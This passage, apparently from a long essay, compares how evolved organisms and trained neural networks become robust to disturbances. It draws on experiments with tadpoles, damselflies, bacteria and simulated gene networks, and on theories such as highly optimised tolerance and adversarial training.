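| Tail depth | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A shrimp diet raised the heritability of body length, gut length and jaw area in crowded tanks, as predicted, but lowered all three in uncrowded tanks. The new diet alone therefore did not expose hidden variation in these traits. Terry and colleagues suggest that crowding and the new diet together cause a level of stress that neither causes alone. They add that *Spea*'s carnivorous tadpoles are most common in ponds that are both crowded and rich in shrimp, where selection could have acted on such variation.

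The shrimp diet "released" variation in jaw area only relative to crowded tadpoles on the usual diet, since heritability was 0.12 with both pressures and 0.21 with neither. Tail depth shows the opposite pattern to the other traits. Terry and colleagues describe it as largely unaffected, but its heritability rose from 0.04 to 0.26, a larger change than any in body length.

Heritability can also rise without any increase in genetic differences. If V_F is 2, V_M is 1 and V_W is 5, heritability is 0.5. If V_W then falls to 2, heritability rises to 0.8, although the families differ no more than before. The reported p-values are extremely small, but they come from comparing thousands of resampled estimates, and almost any difference looks significant with that many. The experiment had only eight families, so it needs repeating with a larger sample.

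### Damselflies at foreign day lengths

Researchers can separate the effect of novelty from the effect of the condition itself by testing a condition that is new to one population but familiar to another. In *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability*, Johansson, Watts and colleagues (2021) did this with damselflies from northern Sweden and Poland. Damselfly larvae use day length to judge how much of the season is left, and northern larvae have less time to grow. The researchers reared families from each region under both northern and southern day lengths.

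Let V be the genetic variance of a trait, with the first letter for the damselflies' origin and the second for the day length. The effect of novelty is then:

(V_NS + V_SN) − (V_NN + V_SS)

Suppose both northern and southern damselflies have a variance of 0.3 under the northern day length and 0.2 under the southern one. Moving the southern damselflies to the northern day length raises their variance from 0.2 to 0.3, so someone who tested only them would attribute the increase to novelty. But moving the northern damselflies to the southern day length lowers their variance from 0.3 to 0.2, so the average effect of novelty across the two groups is zero.

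In the real damselfly data, genetic variance did not generally rise at the foreign day length, either in body size, mass, wing length and development time separately or in the four added together. Development time became somewhat more heritable in southern damselflies under the northern day length, but not in northern damselflies under the southern one. Day length itself clearly affected how the traits were related. In damselflies of both origins, families that took longer to develop also grew larger under the northern day length, while the traits were unrelated under the southern one.

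The study could have missed a modest release of variation, because estimates of genetic variance are imprecise even with 1,156 larvae. The foreign day lengths may also not have been entirely new. Southern damselflies also have to finish growing before the season ends, and their ancestors may have faced shorter seasons during the last ice age. Selection could therefore have acted on the genes that control the response to long northern days, even though the northern and southern populations probably separated about 5,000 years ago, or about 5,000 generations at one generation a year.

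Broader meta-analyses have not found a general release of variation either. Johansson and colleagues report that one by Wood and Brodie found no significant effect of novelty on how much genetic variance differed between environments. Another, by Noble and colleagues, found no overall difference in the amount of genetic variation between ancestral and new environments. Wood and Brodie suggested that their result might reflect the lack of an objective measure of novelty. If studies label merely unusual conditions as new, averaging the results could hide a real effect of novelty. Averaging could also hide increases in some traits and decreases in others, as in the tadpoles.

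Evidence from single species is also mixed. *Predicting the future*, a commentary on nematodes that adapted to high salt, reports that the worms' environment did not influence their genetic variation. *Environmental effects on genetic variance are likely to constrain adaptation* (Walter, Monro and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the environment does change genetic variance, but in ways that probably hinder adaptation to new conditions. The prediction that a new environment routinely exposes hidden variation therefore looks too strong.

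### Orderly failures

When buffering fails, the result can be surprisingly orderly. A phenocopy is an organism that looks like a known mutant because of its environment, without carrying the mutation. Biologists have produced phenocopies in fruit flies with heat, cold, ether and silver nitrate. Some had only a break in a wing vein, while in others the halteres, a pair of small balancing organs, developed into wings. The timing of a heat shock affected which mutant the flies resembled. The treatments were well outside the flies' normal range and greatly reduced survival.

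Matsushita and Raju (2026), in *Evolution of phenocopying in a dynamical model of developmental trajectories*, used simulated networks to investigate how such order could arise. Each network had 40 nodes, whose activities x changed according to:

dxᵢ/dt = F( Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ ) − xᵢ

Jᵢⱼ is the effect of node j on node i, and F is an S-shaped curve so steep that the nodes behave almost like switches. Selection favoured networks in which three of the nodes followed a chosen path throughout development:

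fitness = −(1/T) ∫ Σₘ ( xₘ(t) − x̂ₘ(t) )² dt

Here x̂ₘ(t) is the chosen path for node m and T is the length of development. Mutations altered the table of effects J in every generation, but nothing disturbed the activities.

The researchers then disturbed 200 of the evolved networks in two ways. A shock shifted every node's activity at one moment by a random amount of up to 0.25, and a mutation replaced two of the numbers in J. They did the same to 200 networks found by random sampling, which followed the path acceptably but had not evolved. The evolved networks stayed closer to their path after both kinds of disturbance.

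The networks evolved without any shocks, so the result counts against the strict claim that evolution buffers only against disturbances a lineage has met. This is congruence in reverse, because buffering against mutations also protects against disturbances from outside.

Large disturbances could still push an evolved network far from its path. It then tended to follow one of a few alternative paths, and shocks and mutations often led to the same ones. One network examined closely had three such paths, and each appeared only after shocks at particular times, much as in the fly experiments. In the randomly sampled networks, the paths after disturbance were more scattered and overlapped less.

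Waddington's picture of a ball rolling through valleys helps to explain this. A shock pushes the ball over a ridge into a neighbouring valley, while a mutation reshapes the ground so that the ball rolls there without a push. The evolved networks had fewer stable end states than the random ones, so the ball had fewer places to go. Selection on the whole path seems to matter, since all 200 networks selected that way produced phenocopies, compared with 34 of 200 selected only for their final state.

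Phenocopies complicate the idea that hidden variants should push traits in random directions because selection has never acted on them. Individuals may differ unpredictably in how easily a shock diverts their development, but development limits which traits can result. Biologists could then partly predict how a species will fail in an extreme environment from the mutants they already know. An important gap in the model is that its networks cannot die. Many flies died in the real experiments, and their development may have gone wrong in less orderly ways than the survivors' did.

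### Bacteria with varied histories

Varied training helps some neural networks resist new disturbances, and a varied environment might do the same for a population. Ketola, Mikonranta and colleagues (2013), in *Fluctuating temperature leads to evolution of thermal generalism and preadaptation*, tested this with the bacterium *Serratia marcescens*. Some populations evolved at temperatures that varied between 24 and 38°C every day, and others at a constant 31°C, the average of the varying temperatures. Bacteria from the varying regime grew better across a range of temperatures. They also grew better alongside viruses that infect bacteria and alongside predatory single-celled organisms, neither of which had been part of the regime. Their advantage was less clear with stressful chemicals.

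The advantage with viruses and predators does not necessarily mean that the bacteria resisted them, because a strain that grows faster in general would also have that advantage. Evolving under varying temperatures had a drawback too, because the bacteria became less virulent in fruit flies.

*Escherichia coli populations in unpredictably fluctuating environments evolve to face novel stresses* (Karve, 2015) describes bacteria grown in a broth whose acidity, salt and hydrogen peroxide changed at random every day. After about 170 generations, the bacteria were no fitter than before under any of these three stresses, but they were fitter in four new environments. These environments were chosen because tolerance of them had no known link to tolerance of the original three stresses.

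This result is almost the opposite of local protection. The bacteria had become better at efflux, which uses energy to pump substances out of the cell and might remove many different toxins, including antibiotics. Faster mutation does not explain the result, because no strains with unusually high mutation rates evolved. It is less clear why the bacteria had not improved under the original stresses. Perhaps selection under constantly changing combinations of stresses favoured abilities that tests of single stresses do not detect.

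Variety may not be necessary for such side effects. Karve and Wagner (2022) evolved populations of *E. coli*, each in one of five antibiotics, and tested them in more than 200 other environments. The bacteria had gained the ability to grow in many of these environments through mutations that affect several traits at once. To tell whether a varied environment helped a population cope with a new stress, researchers therefore need to compare that population with others that evolved under each of the earlier stresses alone.

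Varied conditions have broadened some organisms' tolerance within one type of stress. In *Temporal variation favors the evolution of generalists in experimental populations* (2014), fruit flies that evolved under changing temperatures laid more eggs than other lines at every temperature tested. *Evolution of thermal performance curves* cites a similar result for the single-celled organism *Paramecium*. After random daily changes between high and low temperatures, it did at least as well as specialists from either temperature. Neither result shows protection against a new type of stress.

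### Fluctuation without broader tolerance

*Serratia* also provides a clear counterexample. In *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to elevated salt concentrations in pathogenic freshwater bacteria*, Ketola and Hiltunen (2014) evolved populations for 133 days at either a constant salt concentration or one that changed at random every week between 0 and 100 grams per litre. They then measured growth at five salt concentrations. The table shows average growth, measured by how cloudy the culture became.

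| History | Average growth |
|---|---|
| No salt | 0.55 |
| Changing salt | 0.60 |
| Ancestor | 0.70 |
| Constant 80 g/L | 0.71 |
| Constant 100 g/L | 0.79 |

Bacteria from the changing regime did significantly worse than their ancestor, so they had not become generalists even for the stress they had met. The average favours populations from high salt, because four of the five test concentrations were 70 g/L or more. The changing regime included 80 or 100 g/L in only about a third of the weeks, so its bacteria also had less opportunity to evolve tolerance of very salty water. But even without salt, they did no better than any of the others.

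Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, tested whether such results hold more widely. They evolved ten populations of each species at a constant 30°C and ten in a regime that switched between 20, 30 and 40°C every two hours. After 79 days, they tested 720 clones. Across the nine species, bacteria from the fluctuating regime produced more biomass when the temperature fluctuated, though the gain was clear in only two species when each was considered separately. They had no advantage at a constant 20, 30 or 40°C, and at 30°C eight of the nine species grew more slowly than those from the constant regime.

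The bacteria had apparently adapted to rapid change itself, which did not help them at the individual temperatures. In neural network terms, "fluctuating temperature" may be a separate perturbation type from "high temperature" or "low temperature". The nine included two strains of *Serratia marcescens*, and neither gained much biomass under fluctuation. A species difference therefore cannot easily explain why the 2013 result was different. In that experiment, the temperature varied over a day and across a narrower range.

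Whether conditions change regularly or randomly may also matter. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, evolved 24 populations of *E. coli* at temperatures that alternated between 15 and 43°C. Regular alternation favoured generalists, which grew faster than their ancestors at both temperatures, while random alternation favoured specialists in one temperature. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of regularity from the effect of having to grow at both temperatures. In the regular regimes, the temperature changed only once the culture had reached a set density, so a population had to grow at both temperatures to continue, whereas in the random regime it could survive one temperature and do most of its growing at the other.

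Generalists can also be rare because they are hard for evolution to reach. Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, evolved 448 lineages of yeast for about 500 generations in amounts of salt or copper that stayed constant or changed daily. Most lineages from changing conditions gained breadth but lost peak performance. A few improved both with and without the stress, and outcompeted specialists in the specialists' own conditions. The researchers suggest changing conditions may help such generalists evolve, because a mutation that works in only one condition is less useful. They tested each lineage only on the chemical it had evolved with, so the experiment does not show whether these generalists would cope with something new.

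### Cross-tolerance depends on mechanism

Cross-tolerance is resistance to one stress that comes with resistance to another. The efflux pumps in *E. coli* suggest a simple explanation. Suppose a toxin leaks through the cell membrane in both directions at rate k, and pumps remove it at rate p. Once the two flows balance, the concentration inside the cell is:

C_in = C_out · k / (k + p)

If k and p are both 1, the concentration inside is half that outside. If selection by one toxin raises p to 4, the concentration inside falls to a fifth of that outside. The same holds for any other toxin that the pumps carry and that leaks at the same rate, even if the lineage has never met it. The extra pumping does nothing against heat or a toxin that the pumps cannot carry, and it uses energy even when no toxin is present. The same defence can therefore work against two stresses that look unrelated to a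 researcher.

Chemical similarity is only a rough guide to whether adaptation to one stress helps with another. Water fleas that had adapted to cadmium coped better with lead, another metal, but worse with phenol, an organic compound. They coped no better or worse with copper, which is also a metal. Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, cite these results to show that adaptation to one pollutant can help, harm or make no difference with another.

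One experiment used nematodes from a mixed population of 16 wild strains with no recent exposure to pollution. For 22 generations, the worms lived with uranium, high salt, or the two in alternate generations. Each pollutant initially cut fertility by about 60%, so the two were similarly severe. But they harm worms differently. Uranium is thought to reduce the energy worms take from food, while salt draws water out of their cells.

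Worms adapted to salt were less fit in uranium than worms adapted to uranium, but the two groups were about equally fit in salt. Adapting to uranium may also protect against salt, or neither group may have gained much tolerance of salt. Worms from the alternating regime did at least as well in each pollutant as worms adapted to that pollutant alone. When returned to a clean environment, however, the pollution-adapted worms were less fit than worms that had never left it.

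Singh, Samant and Prasad (2022) looked for the same effect in fruit flies by selecting them for resistance to cold shock and testing them against other stresses (*Evolution of cross-tolerance in Drosophila melanogaster as a result of increased resistance*). Such experiments identify which kinds of resistance evolve together, but predicting resistance to a new stress requires knowing which process that stress disturbs and which defence the population has already strengthened.

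### Stresses that come in a usual order

Some apparent cross-tolerance arises because one stress regularly comes before another. A bacterium entering a mammal's gut meets warmth first and then a lack of oxygen, and *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by preparing for a fall in oxygen. Baliga Lab's *Adaptive Prediction* describes how microbes use one change as a cue for the next. In a laboratory test, warmth would seem to protect the bacteria against low oxygen, although the two stresses need not damage the cell in the same way.

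Kubrak, Nylin and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation to fluctuating environments in a selection experiment with Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether a reliable cue helps fruit flies adapt to starvation. In two regimes, the flies faced starvation every other generation. In one, a cold shock early in life always came before starvation. In the other, it sometimes came before starvation and sometimes before good conditions. Flies in a third regime never starved. Resistance to starvation increased in both starved regimes, but more where cold reliably preceded starvation, and fecundity did not fall. Both regimes had the same schedule of starvation, so the greater gain must be due to the link with cold.

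A response of this kind can fail even when each stress is familiar, if the stresses no longer come in the usual order. If oxygen does not fall after warming, the bacterium's preparation is wasteful or harmful. According to Baliga Lab, *E. coli* loses the link between the two within a few hundred generations in a new environment. The earlier formula for the loss of unused capacities gives a main term of about 200 generations for a 1% disadvantage, so the response to a misleading cue could plausibly disappear this fast.

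## Do evolution and machine learning generalise for the same reasons?

When warmed, *E. coli* prepare for low oxygen, relying on a correlation between warmth and low oxygen in their ancestors' environments. Neural networks similarly rely on correlations in their training data. Some theorists argue that this similarity arises because selection and learning follow the same mathematical rule. Others argue that any system highly optimised for expected disturbances becomes fragile to unexpected ones. If either theory is right, networks and organisms have narrow robustness for the same reason, and results from one field could help predict results in the other.

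### Selection as a learning rule

Learning systems often do well on examples they have never seen, and nobody thinks this requires foresight. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) contrast this with the conventional view that natural selection cannot produce adaptations to an environment a lineage has not yet met. If selection changes gene networks in the way that learning changes neural networks, evolved organisms might also do well in some new environments.

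In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) use a model of gene regulation that works as follows:

1. Each gene i starts development with an activity gᵢ between −1 and 1.
2. The genes raise or lower one another's activity, with gene j affecting gene i at strength bᵢⱼ, until they reach an adult pattern p.
3. The environment favours a target pattern s, in which each of the N traits is +1 or −1. The benefit to the organism is w = ½ (1 + (1/N) Σ pᵢsᵢ).
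4. Random mutations slightly change the starting activities and the interactions, and persist only if they raise fitness in the current environment.

The link with learning is easiest to see if development has a single step, pᵢ = gᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼgⱼ. A mutation that adds δ to bᵢⱼ then changes the benefit by δ·sᵢ·gⱼ/(2N). Starting activities evolve much faster than interactions, so gⱼ soon takes the same sign as sⱼ. Selection therefore keeps the mutation if δ has the same sign as sᵢ·sⱼ.

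This is a form of Hebb's rule, an early theory of memory in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* states the genetic version as "genes that are selected together wire together". If one environment favours both wings and antennae and another favours neither, sᵢ·sⱼ is 1 in both environments, and the link between the two traits grows. A later mutation that switches on the wings will tend to switch on the antennae too.

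| Gene network | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Activity of a gene | Activity of a neuron |
| Effect of one gene on another | Connection weight |
| Trait pattern that an environment favours | Training example |
| Environments the lineage has met | Training set |
| New environments | Test set |
| Cost of maintaining interactions between genes | Penalty on weights |

The equivalence depends on several assumptions. Each mutation must spread or disappear before the next one arises, so that a single genotype can represent the whole population. Interactions must evolve slowly, and in the simulations the largest mutation to a starting activity is nearly 4,000 times the size of the largest mutation to an interaction. The model also allows negative gene activity. *How to fit in* argues that such simplifications suit artificial networks better than natural ones. Its own model uses only non-negative concentrations,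 and its simulated cells still sometimes respond suitably to conditions their lineage never encountered.

Hebb's rule is also much simpler than adversarial training because it doesn't search for a worst case. Even for gene networks, *Phenotypes to remember* (Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues, 2020) treats how far memories form by Hebbian-like rules as a question to investigate.

*Pheidole* ants may be a natural example of such a memory. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* reports that researchers induced several species to produce "supersoldiers", an unusually large caste, in the laboratory. This suggests that the ants had kept the developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years without using it. But at a typical mutation rate, an unused capacity should last only around 100,000 generations, so selection probably maintains the genes involved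 because they have other uses.

### Goals made of recurring parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether a varied history helps a population adapt to new goals. They evolved simulated logic circuits to compute functions such as:

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

Some populations evolved towards a goal that changed every 20 generations. For example, a change might replace one XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, with EQ, which is true if the two inputs match. Each new goal combined the same few subgoals. Other populations evolved towards a single fixed goal. The researchers repeated the comparison with simulated RNA molecules, where the goal was a folded shape and each change swapped a hairpin for an open loop.

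Over 100,000 generations, the populations with changing goals became very quick to readapt. When an old goal returned, they often met it within one generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations with a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to reach a changed goal.

Parter and colleagues tested adaptation to new goals by having equal numbers from the two populations compete. When the goal combined old subgoals in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal population took over in about 68% of the RNA contests and 75% of the circuit contests. When one subgoal was entirely new, they won about 70% of the circuit contests, but in the RNA model they adapted no faster than the others. With randomly chosen goals, each side won about half of the circuit contests. A varied history therefore helped only if the new goal had the same structure as the old ones.

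The reason is that a mutation in one part of a circuit that evolved under changing goals affected the other parts about a quarter as much as in the fixed-goal circuits, so an XOR could become an EQ without disrupting the rest. The changing-goal circuits usually needed more logic gates than the best circuits for a single goal. Once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits removed most of the advantage within a few tens of generations.

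### Three patterns out of eight

Kouvaris and colleagues tested how well a lineage can generalise from a few examples. Their simulated organisms resemble insects with four parts, such as wings and antennae. Each part consists of four traits and has two useful states, present or absent, so there are 16 useful patterns. They kept only one pattern from each pair of exact opposites, which left a class of eight. They selected for three of these in turn, then started development from 5,000 random sets of gene activities and recorded which adult patterns appeared.

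The result depended on how long each target lasted. The runs in the table lasted 24 million generations.

| Generations between switches | Patterns that development produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three patterns never selected |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

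No rate of switching led to the whole class. Kouvaris and colleagues then switched targets every 20,000 generations and tried three remedies from machine learning. One was to add random noise to the target in every generation. The other two charged the organism for its gene interactions, so that fitness became w − λc, where λ sets the weight of the cost and c is either:

- Σ|bᵢⱼ| / N², which favours few connections
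- Σbᵢⱼ² / N², which favours weak connections

They measured how far the results were from the full class by:

error = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is how often a pattern appeared, and E is how often it would appear if development represented the whole class. If all eight patterns should be equally common, a network that produced only the three targets, equally often, would have an error of about 1.67.

With noise, the error fell to 0.34 at best and later rose again. A penalty on strong connections had a similar benefit and prevented the later rise. Both methods made unselected patterns more common, but at least one pattern in the class still never appeared. A penalty that favoured few connections brought the error to zero. The variety of outcomes fell from 16 bits to four bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely combinations. The five patterns that selection had never favoured, counted with their opposites,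 must therefore have made up about five eighths of the outcomes.

The two penalties have different effects because three examples contain misleading correlations. Traits within one part always change together, so the average of sᵢ·sⱼ across the targets is 1 or −1. Traits in different parts are unrelated across the full class, but an average of three values of +1 or −1 can't be closer to zero than 1/3. If the penalty on the number of connections reduces the strength of each by 0.5, a true link falls from 1 to 0.5 and a misleading link of 1/3 disappears. The squared penalty shrinks both by the same proportion, so the misleading link stays a third as strong as the true one.

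The cost must also be the right size. A weight λ of 0.22 gave the full class, but at 0.4 the networks learned nothing.

### Canalization as over-fitting

Without noise or costs, the match to past targets kept improving, while the match to the whole class improved at first and then got worse. Kouvaris and colleagues interpret this as over-fitting, in which a learning system memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. On this reading, canalization becomes excessive when development can produce little besides the forms selection has already favoured. Selection still promotes this canalization because offspring that depart from the current target are less fit, and any benefit from their variety would come later.

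A network that avoids over-fitting develops its past targets less often. If it produces every member of the class equally often, it develops one of the three past targets from only about three eighths of random starts. But it also adapts faster. When the researchers fixed the interactions and let only the starting activities evolve, networks with few connections reached the targets in significantly fewer generations, and networks from the other regimes could not reach one of the targets.

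Harder L-infinity training reduced transfer because the network specialised in a type of perturbation. This resembles over-fitting, but it differs from the usual kind, in which a network memorises individual pictures, because the test pictures were new.

### New forms and steady forms

These simulations test whether a population can produce suitable new forms, not whether an existing form stays stable under a new disturbance. The two abilities can conflict. In Parter and colleagues' experiments, the fixed-goal populations were worse at reaching new goals but more robust to mutations. A molecule that switches shape after one mutation can help a population adapt to a new goal, but it is poorly buffered against mutations while the goal stays the same.

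Most of these changes of form also require a genetic change. *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* points out that an earlier memory model needed a mutation to switch between adult forms. Its own model adds a gene that senses the environment, so the same genotype can develop into either form. This is closer to how an organism responds to a new condition within its lifetime, but the response is still a change of form.

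The unselected patterns in Kouvaris and colleagues' class were also only partly new, since each consisted of parts that selection had favoured in other combinations. The equivalent for an image network would be to train on blur and noise separately and test on both together. Generalising from pixel noise to elastic warping is harder, unless the two share some structure that the designer has not noticed.

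### Firebreaks for expected sparks

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) deals more directly with disturbances. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, introduce the theory through an imaginary forest on a grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark that lands on a tree burns every tree connected to it, and empty squares act as firebreaks. The yield is:

Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the share of squares with trees before the fire, and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns. Carlson and Doyle planted a grid of 32 by 32 squares one tree at a time, always where it would raise the expected yield most. Sparks were much more likely in some places than others. The resulting forest had small compartments where sparks were frequent and large ones where they were rare, and its yield was above 0.9.

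Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the problem. In two dimensions, the best area for a compartment is:

s = (k/p)^(2/3)

Here p is the local density of sparks, and k depends on the shape of the compartments and the cost of firebreaks. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the compartments should be 100 times larger. If the small ones each hold 0.1% of the forest, the large ones each hold 10%. This design is good as long as sparks stay rare in the large compartments, but if the sparks move there, the typical loss rises from 0.1% to 10% of the forest.

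The forest is also sensitive to flaws in its design, since one misplaced tree can carry fire across a firebreak. A forest with randomly placed trees has neither weakness, because its expected losses do not depend on where sparks are common, but it yields less timber. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents the combination of robustness and fragility as inevitable in such systems, not an accident of design or evolution.

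Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, showed that mutation and selection can produce the same structure without a designer. They evolved a community of 1,000 small grids of two types. The fitness of "hares" depended on the damage from a single spark in each generation, while the fitness of "tortoises" depended on the average damage over all possible sparks, weighted by their probability. A grid died if its yield fell below 0.4.

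Hares lost their firebreaks in regions where sparks were rare, which let them hold more trees and outcompete the tortoises most of the time. When a spark did land there, nearly all the hares died, except those in a small protected reserve. The tortoises survived and multiplied until the hares recovered. Natural selection is closer to the hares' rule, because individuals compete only under the conditions of their own time. In a variant where sparks were equally likely everywhere, the grids evolved evenly spaced firebreaks and almost never suffered large extinctions. When they were moved to a habitat with uneven sparks, these grids were safe but less productive than the specialists.

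*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* applies HOT to the ageing immune system. In its model, memory cells tuned to past infections gradually replace uncommitted cells. Protection against common infections therefore improves while protection against rare ones declines, even without wear and tear.

### A test in the cell cycle

Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for the mixture of robustness and fragility in three published models of how cells control their division. They randomly varied the models' parameters, typically by up to a factor of ten, and calculated how strongly each parameter affected the system.

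In the model of the checkpoint that responds to DNA damage, 13 of 40 mechanisms accounted for 95% of the total sensitivity. The same share came from 29 of 44 mechanisms in a model of an earlier checkpoint, and from 57 of 74 in a model of the whole cycle. Fragility was concentrated in a small minority of mechanisms only in the first model.

Many of the sensitive mechanisms involved proteins that cancer drugs target, which Nayak and colleagues took as support for HOT. They called this comparison with the literature anecdotal, and some evidence contradicts it. Mice without CDK2, a protein in one of the most sensitive mechanisms, were born healthy, perhaps because other proteins compensated. The study also did not compare the models with networks that had not evolved, or check whether the sensitive mechanisms were those rarely disturbed in ancestral cells. It therefore shows that cells have weak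 points, but not that optimisation for common disturbances created them.

### Does optimisation have to cause fragility?

Newman and colleagues argue that Carlson and Doyle's forest is so vulnerable partly because its designer cares only about average yield. They gave the designer an aversion to large losses by maximising the average of:

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

Here s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1 this is the original problem, and lower values give more weight to disasters. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield was 0.904 for the original design, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Large fires became much rarer, while the average yield fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers expect such a forest to be more robust to misplaced trees and unexpected sparks too, since its largest compartments are smaller, but did not test this.

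They also found that the theory does not match the sizes of real fires. In the model, fires above a given size become about 32 times rarer when that size increases tenfold, compared with about three times rarer for real forest fires. This matters little for the claim about fragility, because Carlson and Doyle say the model isn't meant to represent real forests and that the distribution of event sizes is its least important feature.

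Biological systems may also have a source of broader protection. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, argues that much of their robustness comes from parts with partly overlapping functions. Suppose some workers can do tasks A and B, and others can do B and C. If demand for C rises, those who can do B and C can switch to C, while those who can do A and B take over B. Spare capacity for A thus helps with C even though nobody can do both, which would not happen if the spare workers could do only A. Cells have similar overlaps, such as two pathways for processing glucose that can substitute for each other. Whitacre's paper is an opinion piece supported mainly by simulations, but it gives a plausible reason why protection might extend to demands that played no part in selection.

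### What the theories predict about transfer

The learning account predicts that protection will spread when new conditions share structure with old ones and something prevents the system from fitting the old ones too closely. Some results on networks fit this prediction. For example, penalising how far other attacks could move a network's outputs also protected it against warping. The account is also consistent with the failures of varied training, because variety alone did not produce the full class in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulations either.

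The theory is harder to test on organisms. The mixed results of evolution in fluctuating environments fit it if the successful cases involved shared structure and the others did not, but it is too easy to explain the results this way after seeing them. Parter and colleagues could define the structure of their goals in advance, but a biologist who exposes bacteria to a new toxin would need to know beforehand which cellular processes are affected by both the toxin and the earlier stresses.

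Highly optimised tolerance (HOT) predicts that a highly optimised system will do worse than a less optimised one when disturbances change. Adversarially trained networks fit this prediction in fog, where they do worse than ordinary networks, but they do better against most unforeseen attacks. Training on varied image transformations helped against nearly every corruption, so protecting a network against one disturbance need not make it more fragile to another. HOT also attributes the trade-off to limited resources, such as space for trees in a forest. But when perturbations are mutually exclusive, robustness to one conflicts with robustness to the other even if capacity is unlimited, so that conflict needs a different explanation.

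Organisms do not clearly follow HOT's pattern either. New environments do not routinely expose hidden genetic variation, which they should do if buffering usually failed there. Matsushita and Raju's simulated networks also resisted shocks to which they had never been exposed. HOT can still explain why selection may leave a lineage vulnerable to rare catastrophes, as happened with the hares.

The theories also differ on the value of simplicity. In HOT, robustness comes from added structure such as firebreaks, so penalising structure should leave a system less protected. In Kouvaris and colleagues' simulations, penalising connections broadened the range of forms that development could produce. Researchers could compare the predictions by evolving gene networks with and without such a penalty, then measuring how well the forms they already produce withstand unfamiliar shocks.

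## Where does the comparison break down?

The learning account and highly optimised tolerance both treat training and selection as versions of one process. If they are right, networks and organisms have narrow protection for the same reason:

1. Training and selection reward robustness only against perturbations that occur, either in the training data or in a population's history.
2. Robustness that brings no reward does not arise.
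3. Networks and organisms are therefore robust only to perturbations they have met.

In general, both training and natural selection reward protection only against perturbations that have occurred. A perturbation outside the chosen set adds nothing to the training loss, and a condition that never occurs gives a buffering allele no advantage. Kouvaris and colleagues note that selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. A designer can penalise a network's response to random noise in the hope of broader protection, but the noise is then one of the training perturbations.

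Both networks and organisms can become robust to changes they were never trained or selected to withstand, but for different reasons. A network processes every image with the same weights, so training that makes it less sensitive to one change often makes it less sensitive to others. L2 adversarial training raised scores on images with synthetic snow, although the training attack never added snow. In organisms, one part often does several jobs. For example, efflux pumps can also remove toxins their lineage has never encountered.

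Without that claim, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that neither training nor selection ensures protection against perturbations it did not include. How much protection arises anyway depends on details that differ between the two.

### Averages and worst cases

Selection weights each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose heat affects 20% of individuals and lowers their fitness by 10%, while drought affects 1% and lowers theirs by 60%. An allele that halves the harm from heat has an advantage of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, while one that halves the harm from drought has an advantage of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Selection therefore favours the heat allele more than three times as strongly. A worst-case objective would give all its weight to drought, because 60% is the larger loss.

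Adversarial training trains on the worst-case change to each picture and averages the loss over pictures. Ordinary data augmentation alters training pictures at random and minimises the average loss, which makes it a closer match to selection. Kouvaris and colleagues draw a similar parallel between noise in an organism's environment and noise added to training data.

Augmentation gives a different kind of protection than adversarial training does. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of augmentation. AugMix cut the error rate on randomly corrupted pictures from 30.5% to 15.2%, and PixMix, a related method, cut it to 10.6%. Every network, with or without augmentation, was wrong more than 98% of the time under L-infinity attacks.

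If organisms resemble these networks, they should cope well with common disturbances and badly with rare, well-aimed ones, even of a familiar type. But this comparison gives no reason to expect protection against more types of disturbance. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on random distortions, and those networks still failed on a kind of noise left out of training.

### Parasites as adversaries

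Parasites are the nearest thing in nature to an attacker that searches for weaknesses. Heat doesn't change in response to the organisms it harms, but a virus population can evolve to infect whichever hosts are common. A weakness that rarely mattered can become harmful once parasites exploit it, so parasites bring selection on hosts closer to a worst-case objective.

Parasites are still only a loose match for adversarial attacks. At every update, projected gradient descent computes a new attack on the current network, designed only to raise the network's loss. Parasites improve by mutation over generations, and selection favours those that spread, which are not always the most harmful. They also have no fixed limit like ε and can evolve new ways into a host. Hosts therefore face something more like the changing sequence of attacks in continual training.

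The breadth of the resulting resistance should depend on its mechanism, as with cross-tolerance. If a virus enters a bacterium by attaching to one surface protein, a mutation that removes the protein blocks every virus that needs it, including viruses new to the lineage, but not viruses that attach elsewhere. A defence that recognises one detail of a particular virus is narrower, because the virus can evade it with a small change.

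A good counterpart to testing a network on held-out attacks would be to evolve hosts with one parasite and then expose them to unrelated parasites.

### Gradients, drift and forgetting

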